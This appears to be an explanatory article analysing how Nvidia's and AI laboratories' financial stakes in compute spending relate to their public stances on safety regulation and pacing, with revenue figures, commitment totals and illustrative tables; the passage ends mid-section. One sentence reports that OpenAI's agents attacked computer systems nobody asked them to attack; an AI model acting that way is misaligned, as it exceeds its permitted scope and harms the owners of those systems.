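# Does dependence on chip and compute sales shape the AI industry's stance on safety regulation and the pace of development?

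## What is being asked, and who sells what to whom?

In September 2026, leaders of the AI industry disagreed publicly about how fast the technology should advance. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, called on companies to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. Three days later, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, told a conference audience to "run as fast as you can", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*.

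Nvidia earns more when its customers build more, so Huang's advice can sound like a sales pitch. He makes the same charge against the other side. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reported his suggestion that the alarm about AI-driven cyberattacks also serves as a sales pitch. Such charges combine three claims: that a company has a financial interest in a faster or slower pace, that its public stance fits that interest, and that the interest caused the stance. Accounts and contracts can establish the interest, and anyone can compare them with the company's speeches to see whether the stance fits. Causation is much harder to establish, since people can profit from an opinion they would have held anyway.

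### Following one payment

Suppose an insurance company pays Anthropic a monthly fee so that its staff can use Claude, an AI model, to sort claims. Anthropic is an *AI laboratory*, a company or division of a company that develops the most capable models. Sorting each claim requires computation on specialized chips in a data center. Anthropic needs far more of this computing capacity, or *compute*, than it owns, so it uses part of the insurer's fee to rent more from a cloud company.

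The cloud company may be a *hyperscaler*, one of the largest owners of data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Alphabet, or a *neocloud*, a smaller firm such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips. Both kinds spend heavily on chips, buildings and power equipment before they collect any rent. Spending on lasting assets like these is called *capital spending*. Much of it goes to a *chip supplier*, most often Nvidia, which designs processors but owns no factories. Nvidia pays manufacturers, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, to make the chips.

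Money passes from the insurer to the manufacturer in Taiwan, but the companies make their decisions earlier and in the opposite order. The manufacturer builds factories years ahead, and the cloud company orders chips based on a forecast of what laboratories will want. Laboratories partly back the forecast by signing *compute commitments*, contracts to buy future compute, much of which they must pay for whether or not they use it. 母 (2026), in *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天*, put the compute deals that Anthropic had signed within eleven months at $517 billion for 14.8 gigawatts of capacity, or about $35 billion per gigawatt. That capacity will come online over several years. (The industry measures data centers by the electric power they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) A laboratory with contracts on that scale has much less room to change its plans than the insurer, which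 can drop its subscription fairly quickly.

Customers' fees pay for only part of this spending, and investors supply the rest. Sometimes a chip company invests in a laboratory or a neocloud, which then buys the company's chips. Critics call this *circular financing*. It gives the chip company a stake in the customer's growth as well as revenue from the sale.

A fall in spending would affect companies differently depending on their place in the chain. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that Nvidia's revenue comes from its customers' spending, whereas Alphabet and Meta do the spending and could cut it. Some companies occupy several places at once. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, rents out data centers and designs its own AI chips, so a slower pace could cost one part of the company money and save money for another. According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*,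 Nvidia is a major supplier to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so Huang is disagreeing with a customer when he disputes Amodei's warnings.

To estimate what "slower" would cost, we need to distinguish training a model from running it. In *training*, computers adjust the billions of numbers inside a model, over weeks or months, until its answers improve. The laboratory pays for this before the first sale, and the cost doesn't depend on how many customers it gets. *Running* the finished model, also called inference, leaves those numbers fixed and costs a little for every request, so the bill grows with use. The same chips can often do both jobs. Calls for pacing concern the growth of capabilities, and so mainly training and the experiments around it, whereas the insurer is paying to run a finished model.

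A slower pace of development need not leave chips idle. Amodei estimated that businesses are getting only 5 to 10 percent of the value that existing models could give them, according to 虎嗅网's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta and opposes a coordinated slowdown, wants most compute to go to serving people rather than to a race for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors, as 母 reported. In practice, the two uses overlap. New capabilities bring in new customers, and current training methods involve running a model on tasks over and over.

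### The policies at stake

A headline that a company "supports regulation" carries little information, because the word covers measures that fall on different firms.

| Policy | What it would do | Who feels it first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls | Limit sales of advanced chips to certain countries, China above all | Chip suppliers |
| Testing | Have outsiders examine models and safety practices | AI laboratories |
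| Licensing | Forbid some training or releases without government permission | AI laboratories |
| State AI laws | Set rules in a single US state | Laboratories and companies that use their models there |
| Liability | Make a company pay for harm that its product causes | Whoever sold or used the product |
| Pacing | Slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up | AI laboratories, then their suppliers |

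Export controls reduce a chip supplier's sales but don't restrict what an American laboratory can train. They may even help the laboratory by holding back its foreign competitors. Nvidia has won approval to resume exporting some AI chips to China, while the Commerce Department investigates possible export violations involving its Blackwell chips, according to Axios. A laboratory that favors strict export controls and a chip supplier that opposes them could still agree on every other row of the table.

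People who all endorsed Amodei's essay disagree about who should test AI models. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) compares their positions. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Elon Musk, who founded the laboratory xAI, wants competitors to spend a week or two reviewing each other's new models and doubts that officials could judge them. Licensing goes further than any of these proposals, because a government could then refuse a model as well as examine it. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are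 "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong, and a license is one way to require this.

State laws and national rules can substitute for each other, so a company may support a national testing requirement because it hopes to avoid fifty state ones. OpenAI says it wants both mandatory national requirements and state legislation that strengthens safety more broadly.

People on both sides of the argument cite liability. Zuckerberg said that AI companies already face "significant liability" and so have enough reason to be careful, and Huang likewise holds that markets and existing product liability law suffice, as 虎嗅网 reported. The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, uses liability to argue for more government involvement. He endorses former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's suggestion that the commission could hold AI companies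 responsible for harm much more aggressively than it does.

As Amodei described it, pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have. It does not mean halting training, so it is milder than many of the headlines about it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects progress to stay rapid, though slower than it could be. Huang and Zuckerberg accept that a single company should hold back a product it does not trust, but they reject coordination, whether by agreement or by law. The main dispute is therefore over who decides when to wait. It is also partly a legal question, because competitors who agree to hold back can violate antitrust law, and Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination would need government support.

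### Four explanations of a convenient opinion

When a stance fits an interest, the most suspicious explanation is *deliberate strategy*, meaning that executives know what would pay and say it. The investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, read the call for pacing this way. He argued that language models will never amount to general intelligence, so there is nothing to slow, and that a slowdown would protect the leading firms as competitors close in. He added that talk of dangerous power is good publicity before a share offering, and that it gives cover if growth is slowing anyway and the offerings slip. Burry offers no evidence that anyone acted on these motives. His last two points also cover opposite outcomes, since a laboratory could be accused of hyping its shares if it goes public and of hiding weakness if it waits. Axios recorded Huang's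 version, which is that some companies hope for regulations "to their advantage". That would be *regulatory capture*, the steering of public rules toward a private interest, though Huang has his own interest in persuading Washington of this.

People can also believe what suits them. Karpf thinks Amodei means what he writes, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would have the government require every company to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. On this account, an executive choosing among several defensible policies looks harder for flaws in the ones that would cost the company more, and is sincerely convinced by the one that would cost it least.

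A third possibility is *selection*, which doesn't require anyone to change their mind. People who expect AI to be enormously valuable and manageable are the most likely to found AI companies, fund them and rise inside them, while those who doubt this stay away or leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Each such departure shifts the average opinion of those who remain. Selection can also work in the other direction. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a laboratory that presents itself as more safety-minded, so worried people are probably over-represented there.

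The argument may also be right. A company can profit from a true belief, as smoke detector makers profit from the belief that houses catch fire. Zuckerberg argues that people will refuse to use AI agents that do not do as they ask, which gives every laboratory a commercial reason to make its models obey. This belief suits Meta's interests, but whether it is true depends on whether customers can spot a badly behaved agent before it does damage, and whether the damage falls on them or on strangers. Meta's accounts contain no evidence on either point. Several of these explanations can hold at once, even for one person.

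### Tests for distortion

*Distortion* is the difference between what a company says about risk and what it would say without the commercial interest. Nobody can observe what Nvidia would say if it sold no chips, so all the evidence is indirect.

If financial interest drives a stance, the stance should change when the interest does. Amodei dates his work on AI risk to 2016, before Anthropic existed, which is evidence against the idea that he took up the subject to serve the company. His call for a slowdown is newer. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, and that he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. But over the same years Anthropic took on an enormous compute bill and made plans for a share offering, so the timing doesn't show whether the evidence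 or the financial interest changed his stance. Statements can also change while the interest stays the same. Nvidia was selling chips in both August and September, but in August Huang advised laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control, and in September he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

Comparing firms helps with this, because they all see roughly the same evidence about AI but earn their money differently. If chip sellers dismissed the risks and chip buyers stressed them, financial interest would seem to predict a firm's stance well. The September statements fit that pattern only loosely. Zuckerberg's company buys chips, but he sided with Huang, who sells them, on coordination. Satya Nadella, whose company Microsoft rents out data centers, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want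 a handful of companies to control it. A pattern across so few firms would be weak evidence of cause anyway, because their leaders also differ in temperament, politics and technical outlook.

A *statement against interest*, a position that predictably loses the speaker money or political favor, deserves more weight than a convenient one. But it is hard to tell how much the speaker is giving up. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns. That decision was expensive if investors were eager to buy shares, but safety was a convenient excuse if they were not. Warnings can also earn the speaker a reputation for honesty that is useful later. The test works best when the loss is visible beforehand and the speaker has no obvious way to recover it.

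Internal documents can expose deliberate strategy, because someone whose public position is strategic will tell colleagues something different. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Nadella sent Microsoft staff a memo endorsing broader outside testing and warning that companies must take time to make the technology safe. The memo matches his public statements, which counts somewhat in his favor, though executives write memos knowing that they leak. This consistency doesn't rule out self-serving belief or selection, since someone who has persuaded himself will say the same thing in private and in public.

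The laboratories look worse when judged by their conduct, which is harder to fake. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that no laboratory had announced a halt to training, and that until they do "they're not actually slowing down". Huamani and Chan (2026) observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the laboratories could in theory slow down at any time. Still, a company that keeps training while its rivals do may sincerely want everyone to slow down, because stopping alone would lose it the lead and might not change the overall pace. It would also be a mistake to give companies too much credit for steps that demand little of them. Anthropic has promised to seat outside evaluators in its offices, and Karpf asks who will pay them. He argues that evaluators funded by Anthropic's own backers would hardly be independent, and that evaluators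 earning a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He adds that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for the scheme, have force only because the government requires them. The most telling conduct would be for a company to give up revenue with no promise that its rivals will follow.

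## Why does a chip supplier gain from faster AI development?

In the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centers. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) puts the data center share at about 93%. Everything else Nvidia sells, including the video game graphics cards it started with, brought in about $8.2 billion.

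Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for the goods it sold. It spent another $9.2 billion on research and administration, and those costs don't fall when a customer cancels an order. Each dollar of lost sales therefore reduces Nvidia's pre-tax profit by roughly 75 cents.

Huang had resigned earlier in November, before these results were presented, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, was running the company in the interim. Nvidia still earns its money the same way, so his successors' statements about AI risk will help show how much of its stance comes from commercial interest and how much came from Huang's temperament. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, so the forecast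 implies that weekly sales will rise by about 4%, after rising 20% in the quarter just ended.

In its filing for the quarter that ended on 26 July, Nvidia (2026) divided its data center sales by type of buyer. Hyperscalers bought $48.7 billion (55%), while neoclouds, AI start-ups, other businesses and governments bought $40.3 billion. Sales to the second group grew by 138% in a year, compared with 102% for hyperscalers. But part of that growth came from hyperscalers renting capacity from neoclouds, so the split understates how much Nvidia depends on the largest companies.

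Other chip companies also gain from a larger AI buildout, but they have more business outside AI than Nvidia does to support them if AI spending falls. AMD, which competes with Nvidia in AI processors, also sells the main processors for ordinary servers, personal computers and game consoles. Broadcom helps Google and others design their own AI chips and has a large software business. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes chips for phones and cars. It also works for Nvidia's competitors, so it may lose little when a buyer switches from one designer to another.

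### Sales follow growth

A cloud company pays for a chip once and then uses it for years. Nvidia's revenue in a given year therefore depends mainly on how much compute its customers add, and much less on how much they already run. Suppose customers own a stock of compute *K* at the start of the year, expand it by a fraction *g*, and replace a fraction *r* of it because it has worn out or become obsolete. They must then buy

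sales = (*g* + *r*) × *K*

With a stock of 100 and a replacement rate of 20%, three different growth rates give these results:

| Growth of the stock | Bought for growth | Bought as replacement | Total sales | Stock at year's end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50 | 20 | 70 | 150 |
| 25% | 25 | 20 | 45 | 125 |
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

Halving the growth of customers' compute cuts chip sales by 36%, even though customers still add a quarter to their compute that year. If they only keep their compute constant, sales fall by 71%. Economists call this the accelerator effect, and it is why machinery makers usually suffer more in a slowdown than the factories that use the machines.

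The 36% fall is relative to what Nvidia would otherwise have sold that year. Compared with the year before, sales fall much less. After one year of 50% growth, the stock stands at 150, and a second such year would bring sales of 105. If growth halves in the second year instead, customers buy 37.5 for growth and 30 as replacements. That total of 67.5 is slightly less than the 70 they bought the year before, so sales would be roughly flat instead of rising sharply.

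Slower growth reduces chip sales less when customers replace their chips often. If they replaced half their chips every year, halving growth would lower sales by only 25%. The limited evidence suggests that replacement is slow. In November 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, customers were still using all of their older chips, including the Ampere generation from 2020. A shortage of new chips keeps old ones in service, though, so replacement could speed up as supply improves. Operators short of electricity also have a reason to retire old chips early, because newer ones do more work with the same power.

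The 50% growth rate is, if anything, too low for recent years, since Nvidia's data center revenue rose by 110% in the year to October. When purchases double every year, each year's purchases roughly equal the total for all earlier years (8 against 1 + 2 + 4), and nearly all of them go into expansion.

The formula counts units of compute rather than dollars of revenue, and each generation of chips delivers more computation per dollar. If the price of a unit falls by 30% in a year, Nvidia has to sell 43% more units to keep its revenue level, which makes it more dependent on growth than the table suggests. Supply shortages reduce that dependence. Nvidia reported in August that supply was still constrained, and with customers waiting, a modest fall in demand would shorten the queue before it reduced sales. The formula also ignores competitors, who could take sales from Nvidia in a fast market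 as well as a slow one. Finally, *g* is the growth in all installed compute, which need not fall in proportion when the capabilities of the best models grow more slowly.

### Orders placed years ahead

Nvidia has already promised to pay for much of the growth it expects. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, mainly for memory chips and manufacturing capacity. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that they had reached $390 billion by November, or $540 billion including promises to customers.

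The goods Nvidia sold in the October quarter cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, it would need more than three years to use up $390 billion of supplies. This estimate is rough, because some of the $390 billion pays for factory capacity and memory has become more expensive.

The July filing lists commitments of $92 billion by January 2027, then $87 billion and $88 billion in the next two fiscal years. Nvidia's cost of goods was about $96 billion a year at the time, so those commitments required sales to hold up after January but not to keep rising. Sales hold up only while the stock of compute keeps growing. In the example above, the stock would have to grow by about 27% in the second year for sales to stay at 70.

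Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of these agreements before it places firm orders, so the full sum probably overstates what it would owe in a slump. Still, when export controls cut off demand in 2025 for the H20, a single chip sold in a single market, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and for parts it had agreed to buy.

Some of the new capacity is due so far in the future that no one can forecast demand for it with much confidence. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese company that makes the base layers on which chips are mounted, plans to expand its capacity for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold in the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia is also investing billions of dollars in production lines at SPIL, which assembles finished chips into larger modules, to get more capacity by mid-2029.

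Large orders also have a competitive purpose. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that the orders deny rivals enough production capacity at TSMC and elsewhere, and reports that before he left, Huang had apparently begun to question whether the strategy was sustainable. Competitors will struggle to find factories to make their chips if demand keeps climbing, but Nvidia will have paid for capacity it can't use if demand stalls.

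A few buyers will decide which of these happens. In the six months to July, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of Nvidia's revenue, and at the end of that period five customers owed 70% of the money due to it from sales. A direct customer may be a manufacturer that assembles servers for someone else, so we can't tell from these percentages which cloud companies or laboratories ultimately paid. Nvidia estimates that a meaningful amount of its revenue came from one "AI research and deployment company" renting from cloud companies. It doesn't name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in those words.

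Such concentration gives Nvidia a reason to want more AI laboratories as well as faster ones. A customer that provides a tenth of its sales can bargain over prices or, like Google and Amazon, design its own chips. In the July filing, Nvidia warned investors that AI regulation could "reduce the number of new entrants and customers". Strict licensing might suit an established laboratory by keeping newcomers out, but it would leave Nvidia with fewer buyers, so on this point Nvidia's interests diverge from those of its largest customers.

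Nvidia's employees share this exposure because the company pays them partly in stock. At the end of July they held 168 million unvested share awards, and Nvidia expected to record $19.4 billion in stock-based pay expenses, most of it over an average of 2.6 years. Some of the awards depend on the company's performance or share price. These totals cover the whole workforce and don't show what any one executive stands to gain. For Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and was one of its largest individual shareholders, the value of his existing shares mattered far more than his annual pay.

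### When the supplier pays the customer

Nvidia also invests in the companies that buy its chips. If it pays a neocloud $10 billion for newly issued shares, and the neocloud spends the money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia records $10 billion in revenue and, at its usual margin, about $7.5 billion in gross profit. It records the shares as an asset, so the $10 billion it paid for them doesn't count as an expense. Overall, Nvidia has spent only about $2.5 billion in cash, which is what the chips cost to make, and it now owns part of the neocloud.

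Whether this was a good deal depends on the neocloud's own customers. If they rent the chips, the shares keep their value and the neocloud can borrow to buy more. If they don't, the shares lose value and the orders stop, but Nvidia has already recorded the revenue from the original sale. Critics of circular financing worry that such sales make demand look stronger than it is, which encourages other investors to put money in. A neocloud mixes Nvidia's money with loans and other investors' cash, so outsiders can't trace a particular dollar from Nvidia to the neocloud and back.

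Published totals can exaggerate how much Nvidia invests in its customers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026), Nvidia bought $40.6 billion of marketable securities and $17.5 billion of private ones in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, up from $26.6 billion and $1.5 billion the year before. But marketable securities include bonds, which companies use to hold spare cash. Nvidia's later accounts list debt securities and shares separately, and in the first half of that fiscal year it bought $14.1 billion of debt securities and only $1.2 billion of shares. At the end of the year, the publicly traded shares it held were worth $17.7 billion in total. Most of the $40.6 billion therefore probably went into bonds rather than into customers.

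The $17.5 billion in private securities is a better guide to that year, and equals about 8% of Nvidia's $215.9 billion in reported revenue for the same period. The investments have since grown much larger. In the six months to July 2026, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies, equal to 24% of its revenue and slightly more than it spent buying back its own shares. It then held equity investments of $99 billion and had promised another $25 billion. Not all of this went to customers, since Nvidia also invests in companies that finance data centers and in other private firms.

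Critics most often mention Nvidia's customers OpenAI and CoreWeave, but Anthropic belongs on the list too. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which agreed at the same time to buy from Microsoft $30 billion of computing capacity that runs on Nvidia's chips. The money would pass through Microsoft before returning to Nvidia.

Nvidia also supports buyers in ways other than investing in their shares. Under agreements it introduced in the quarter to July, a neocloud buys Nvidia's chips and Nvidia promises to rent the capacity, typically for six years, if nobody else does. The neocloud can take capacity back from Nvidia whenever another customer offers a better price, and Nvidia may then receive a share of the income. Nvidia's promises under these agreements totaled $36 billion in July.

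In August, Nvidia also agreed to guarantee OpenAI's leases on a data center campus in Ohio, up to $105 billion. In return, the site will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively. It will have about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity, built in nine phases. The guarantee for each phase takes effect when its 20-year lease begins, and the first phase is due in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia may have to cover part of the rent and power payments, or it may take over the lease or look for another tenant. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but it may be unable to do so if it cannot pay its rent.

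In defense of supporting its partners, Nvidia told investors that neoclouds and laboratories have significant demand for compute but cannot yet get the long contracts and cheap financing that large companies can. It expects hyperscalers to keep arranging their own land and power, and says it will support other projects only where it can see customer demand. In August, Nvidia added that demand had broadened from a single laboratory driving the buildout a year earlier to several expanding at once.

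This defense has some merit. Car makers have lent money to car buyers for a century, and a young company can have real customers despite a poor credit rating. It also implies that some of Nvidia's customers could not buy on the present scale without Nvidia's help. The agreements with neoclouds will provide some evidence about who is right, because Nvidia has to rent less of the capacity as other customers rent more. If Nvidia ends up renting much of it, outside demand was weaker than the company believed.

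A slump would hurt Nvidia in several ways, which matters for its attitude to pacing. It would sell fewer chips, its shares in customers would lose value, and it might have to pay for data centers that others had planned to use. Gains on shares, most of them unrealized, already made up 17% of Nvidia's pre-tax profit in the six months to July.

Nvidia has much more money at stake in data center sales than in its shares of OpenAI and Anthropic. Those shares could in principle give it a reason to favor a slower pace, if that made the laboratories more profitable. But at the October rate, its data center sales come to about $430 billion a year. A 36% fall would reduce its gross profit by about $115 billion a year, more than its whole portfolio of shares was worth in July.

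### The reported accounting inquiry

In November 2026, newspapers reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was investigating Nvidia. Reuters, citing "two people briefed on the matter", reported that the inquiry concerns accounting practices, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia's Accounting Practices Now Being Investigated by America's SEC* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* reports that the inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges.

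The precise subject of the SEC inquiry remains unknown. It may concern a change in how Nvidia reports sales by country. Nvidia used to assign sales by the customer's billing address and now uses the location of the customer's headquarters, which removed Singapore from the breakdown although Nvidia does significant business there. American authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that dealt with Nvidia, over suspected shipments of restricted chips to China, and Huang resigned after revelations about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Hürriyet Daily News reported that nobody had established whether the SEC inquiry was connected to any of this.

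None of these accounts links the inquiry to Nvidia's investments in its customers. Elon Musk wrote that many of Nvidia's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract", according to *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* (Tangermann, 2026). If he is right, Nvidia may find some of those deals harder to enforce now that Huang has gone, and its obligations will be harder for outsiders to count. Musk's companies buy Nvidia's chips, so he may know something about its dealings, but Tangermann cites no evidence for his claim.

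Even a finding of improper accounting would reveal little about Nvidia's position on AI safety. It might show that managers wanted growth to look faster than it was, but reporting on the inquiry has so far not covered whether they also played down the dangers of AI to protect that growth.

### Why a slower pace might cost less than it seems

The stock of compute could keep growing if laboratories trained less but customers used existing models more. Suppose that half of the 50 units bought for growth in the example are for training and experiments, and the other half are for running models. If pacing halved the training purchases and changed nothing else, Nvidia's total sales would fall from 70 units to 57.5, or 18%. If demand for running models also rose by 12.5 units, its sales would stay at 70.

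Amodei's estimate that businesses get only a small fraction of the value that existing models could provide suggests there is room for such a rise in demand for running models. But nobody outside Nvidia can say how large the rise would have to be, because the company does not report revenue from training and from running models separately, as Blackwood points out. With fewer new capabilities to attract customers, demand for running models might also grow more slowly just when Nvidia needed it to speed up.

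Safety work also needs chips. Evaluators run a model thousands of times to see how it behaves, and some monitoring systems use a second model to check the first one's output. If such checks required customers to own 5% more compute, the customers in the example would buy five extra units once, then one unit a year to replace those that wore out. Nvidia would gain from those sales, but they would not make up for the 25 units lost when growth halves. Spending on safety would have to keep growing quickly to replace the lost growth.

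A serious accident could cost Nvidia much more than a managed slowdown. The company told investors that AI rules could "delay or halt deployment of new systems using our products", and a disaster would make drastic rules more likely. Frightened customers might also stop buying even without new rules. A chip supplier that took this risk seriously would have a commercial reason to support some testing, and perhaps a somewhat slower pace, to protect its later sales.

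This commercial reason to prevent an accident is probably weaker than the incentive to sell more chips now. Nvidia collects the revenue from a faster buildout within a few years, roughly the period covered by its supply commitments and its employees' unvested shares, while an accident might come later or never. People outside the company would also bear much of the harm, while Nvidia receives the revenue from an extra sale. The incentive to prevent an accident also depends on how likely managers think one is. In September, Huang put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at zero, and someone who believes that has no commercial reason to give up sales to prevent one.

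## What would AI laboratories and cloud companies gain or lose from a slower pace?

When Nvidia's customers buy less compute, Nvidia loses sales but the customers keep the money. Whether a laboratory or a cloud company would gain overall depends on how much revenue it would lose and how much of its spending it could still cancel. Anthropic published many of the relevant figures on 26 October 2026, in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO).

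In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion, about fourteen times that of a year earlier. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of it came from businesses that pay by usage. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, while Kahn put compute and infrastructure for research and future models at $9.7 billion.

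The $9.7 billion may include other research costs, such as salaries. Anthropic says it makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. If that held for the whole half-year, it spent at most about $8 billion on compute, which leaves less than $6 billion for research. Either way, Anthropic probably spends at least twice as much on future models as on running existing ones.

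A laboratory that spends about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on running its models would make a great deal of money if it stopped developing new ones and kept its customers. But its customers might leave. "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space", said Michael Levine, finance chief of the software company Fireblocks, in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). He thinks any company's next product could overtake everyone else's.

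### Customers can leave, but the bills stay

Suppose a laboratory has revenue of 40 this year and owes 60 for compute next year. If revenue doubles to 80, it can pay the bill and have 20 left for salaries and other costs. If revenue grows by 25%, to 50, it is 10 short before paying any salaries, and must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to cover the gap. Most companies would welcome 25% growth, but this one is in trouble because it committed to buying the compute before it knew how much it would sell.

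A laboratory in that position can try to raise revenue by cutting prices or by offering better models. Price cuts are expensive. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Better models let a laboratory win customers while giving up less revenue on each sale, so compute bills give it a reason to develop them quickly.

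Anthropic has signed contracts of this kind on a very large scale. According to the October prospectus, it had committed at least $475 billion to cloud services, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. By 10 November the total had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due from 2031 to 2045.

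Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If it uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can leave Amazon's contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Microsoft's contract also lets Anthropic cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

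About $213.8 billion of the total is less firm because it depends on conditions, such as whether a supplier can raise the money to build, or on contracts with termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Only about $4.3 billion of this falls in the first twelve months, so almost all the near-term bills are firm. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements that don't yet have a fixed price.

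Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with limited or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, and it had promised cloud companies at least $44 for every dollar of those sales. It has started to offer discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums.

Anthropic told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so they tend to dwell on what could go wrong. Judging by the numbers, the pressure appears fairly mild for now and likely to increase later in the decade.

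At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, so it could cover the $70.7 billion by growing about 4%, whereas the laboratory in the example needed to grow 50%. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the bills average about $117 billion a year. By Sean's count, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the third quarter. To keep compute at that share, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year by around 2029, three times its present pace, or growth of roughly 50% a year. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone. The industry could therefore advance considerably more slowly without ruining Anthropic, provided its customers stayed and it didn't sign many more compute contracts.

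Anthropic also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then received $91.6 billion from the IPO and sold another $26 billion of shares privately, as Anthropic (2026) announced in November. Before fees, the total is about $250 billion. If the later bills were spread evenly, this would pay for all of Anthropic's committed compute until about the spring of 2029, even if its revenue only covered its other costs.

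Amodei said in December 2025 that too little compute would send customers to competitors, while too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay. He added that the company plans around a level of growth that its forecasts suggest it will beat about nine times out of ten. That protects it against ordinary shortfalls in growth, but may not protect it against a law that slows the whole industry, unless the forecasts allowed for one.

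Anthropic shareholders who want faster growth will have little power to demand it. According to the company's *Form S-1* (2026), the founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people it affects. Its directors can accept lower earnings, but they can't unilaterally reduce what the company owes Google.

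### Slowing alone and slowing together

Two hypothetical laboratories, A and B, split a market worth 100 a year equally. Each spends a fifth of its revenue on running its models and 30 on research. If both keep up their pace, each takes in 50, spends 10 on running its models, and has 10 left after research.

A laboratory that slows does half as much research, which would cut its research bill from 30 to 15 if it could cancel all the compute it no longer needs. Suppose it must still pay 10 of that saving, so the bill falls only to 25. If it slows alone, customers worth 15 a year move to its rival. Each cell below gives A's profit, then B's.

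| | B keeps its pace | B slows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A keeps its pace | 10, 10 | 22, 3 |
| A slows | 3, 22 | 15, 15 |

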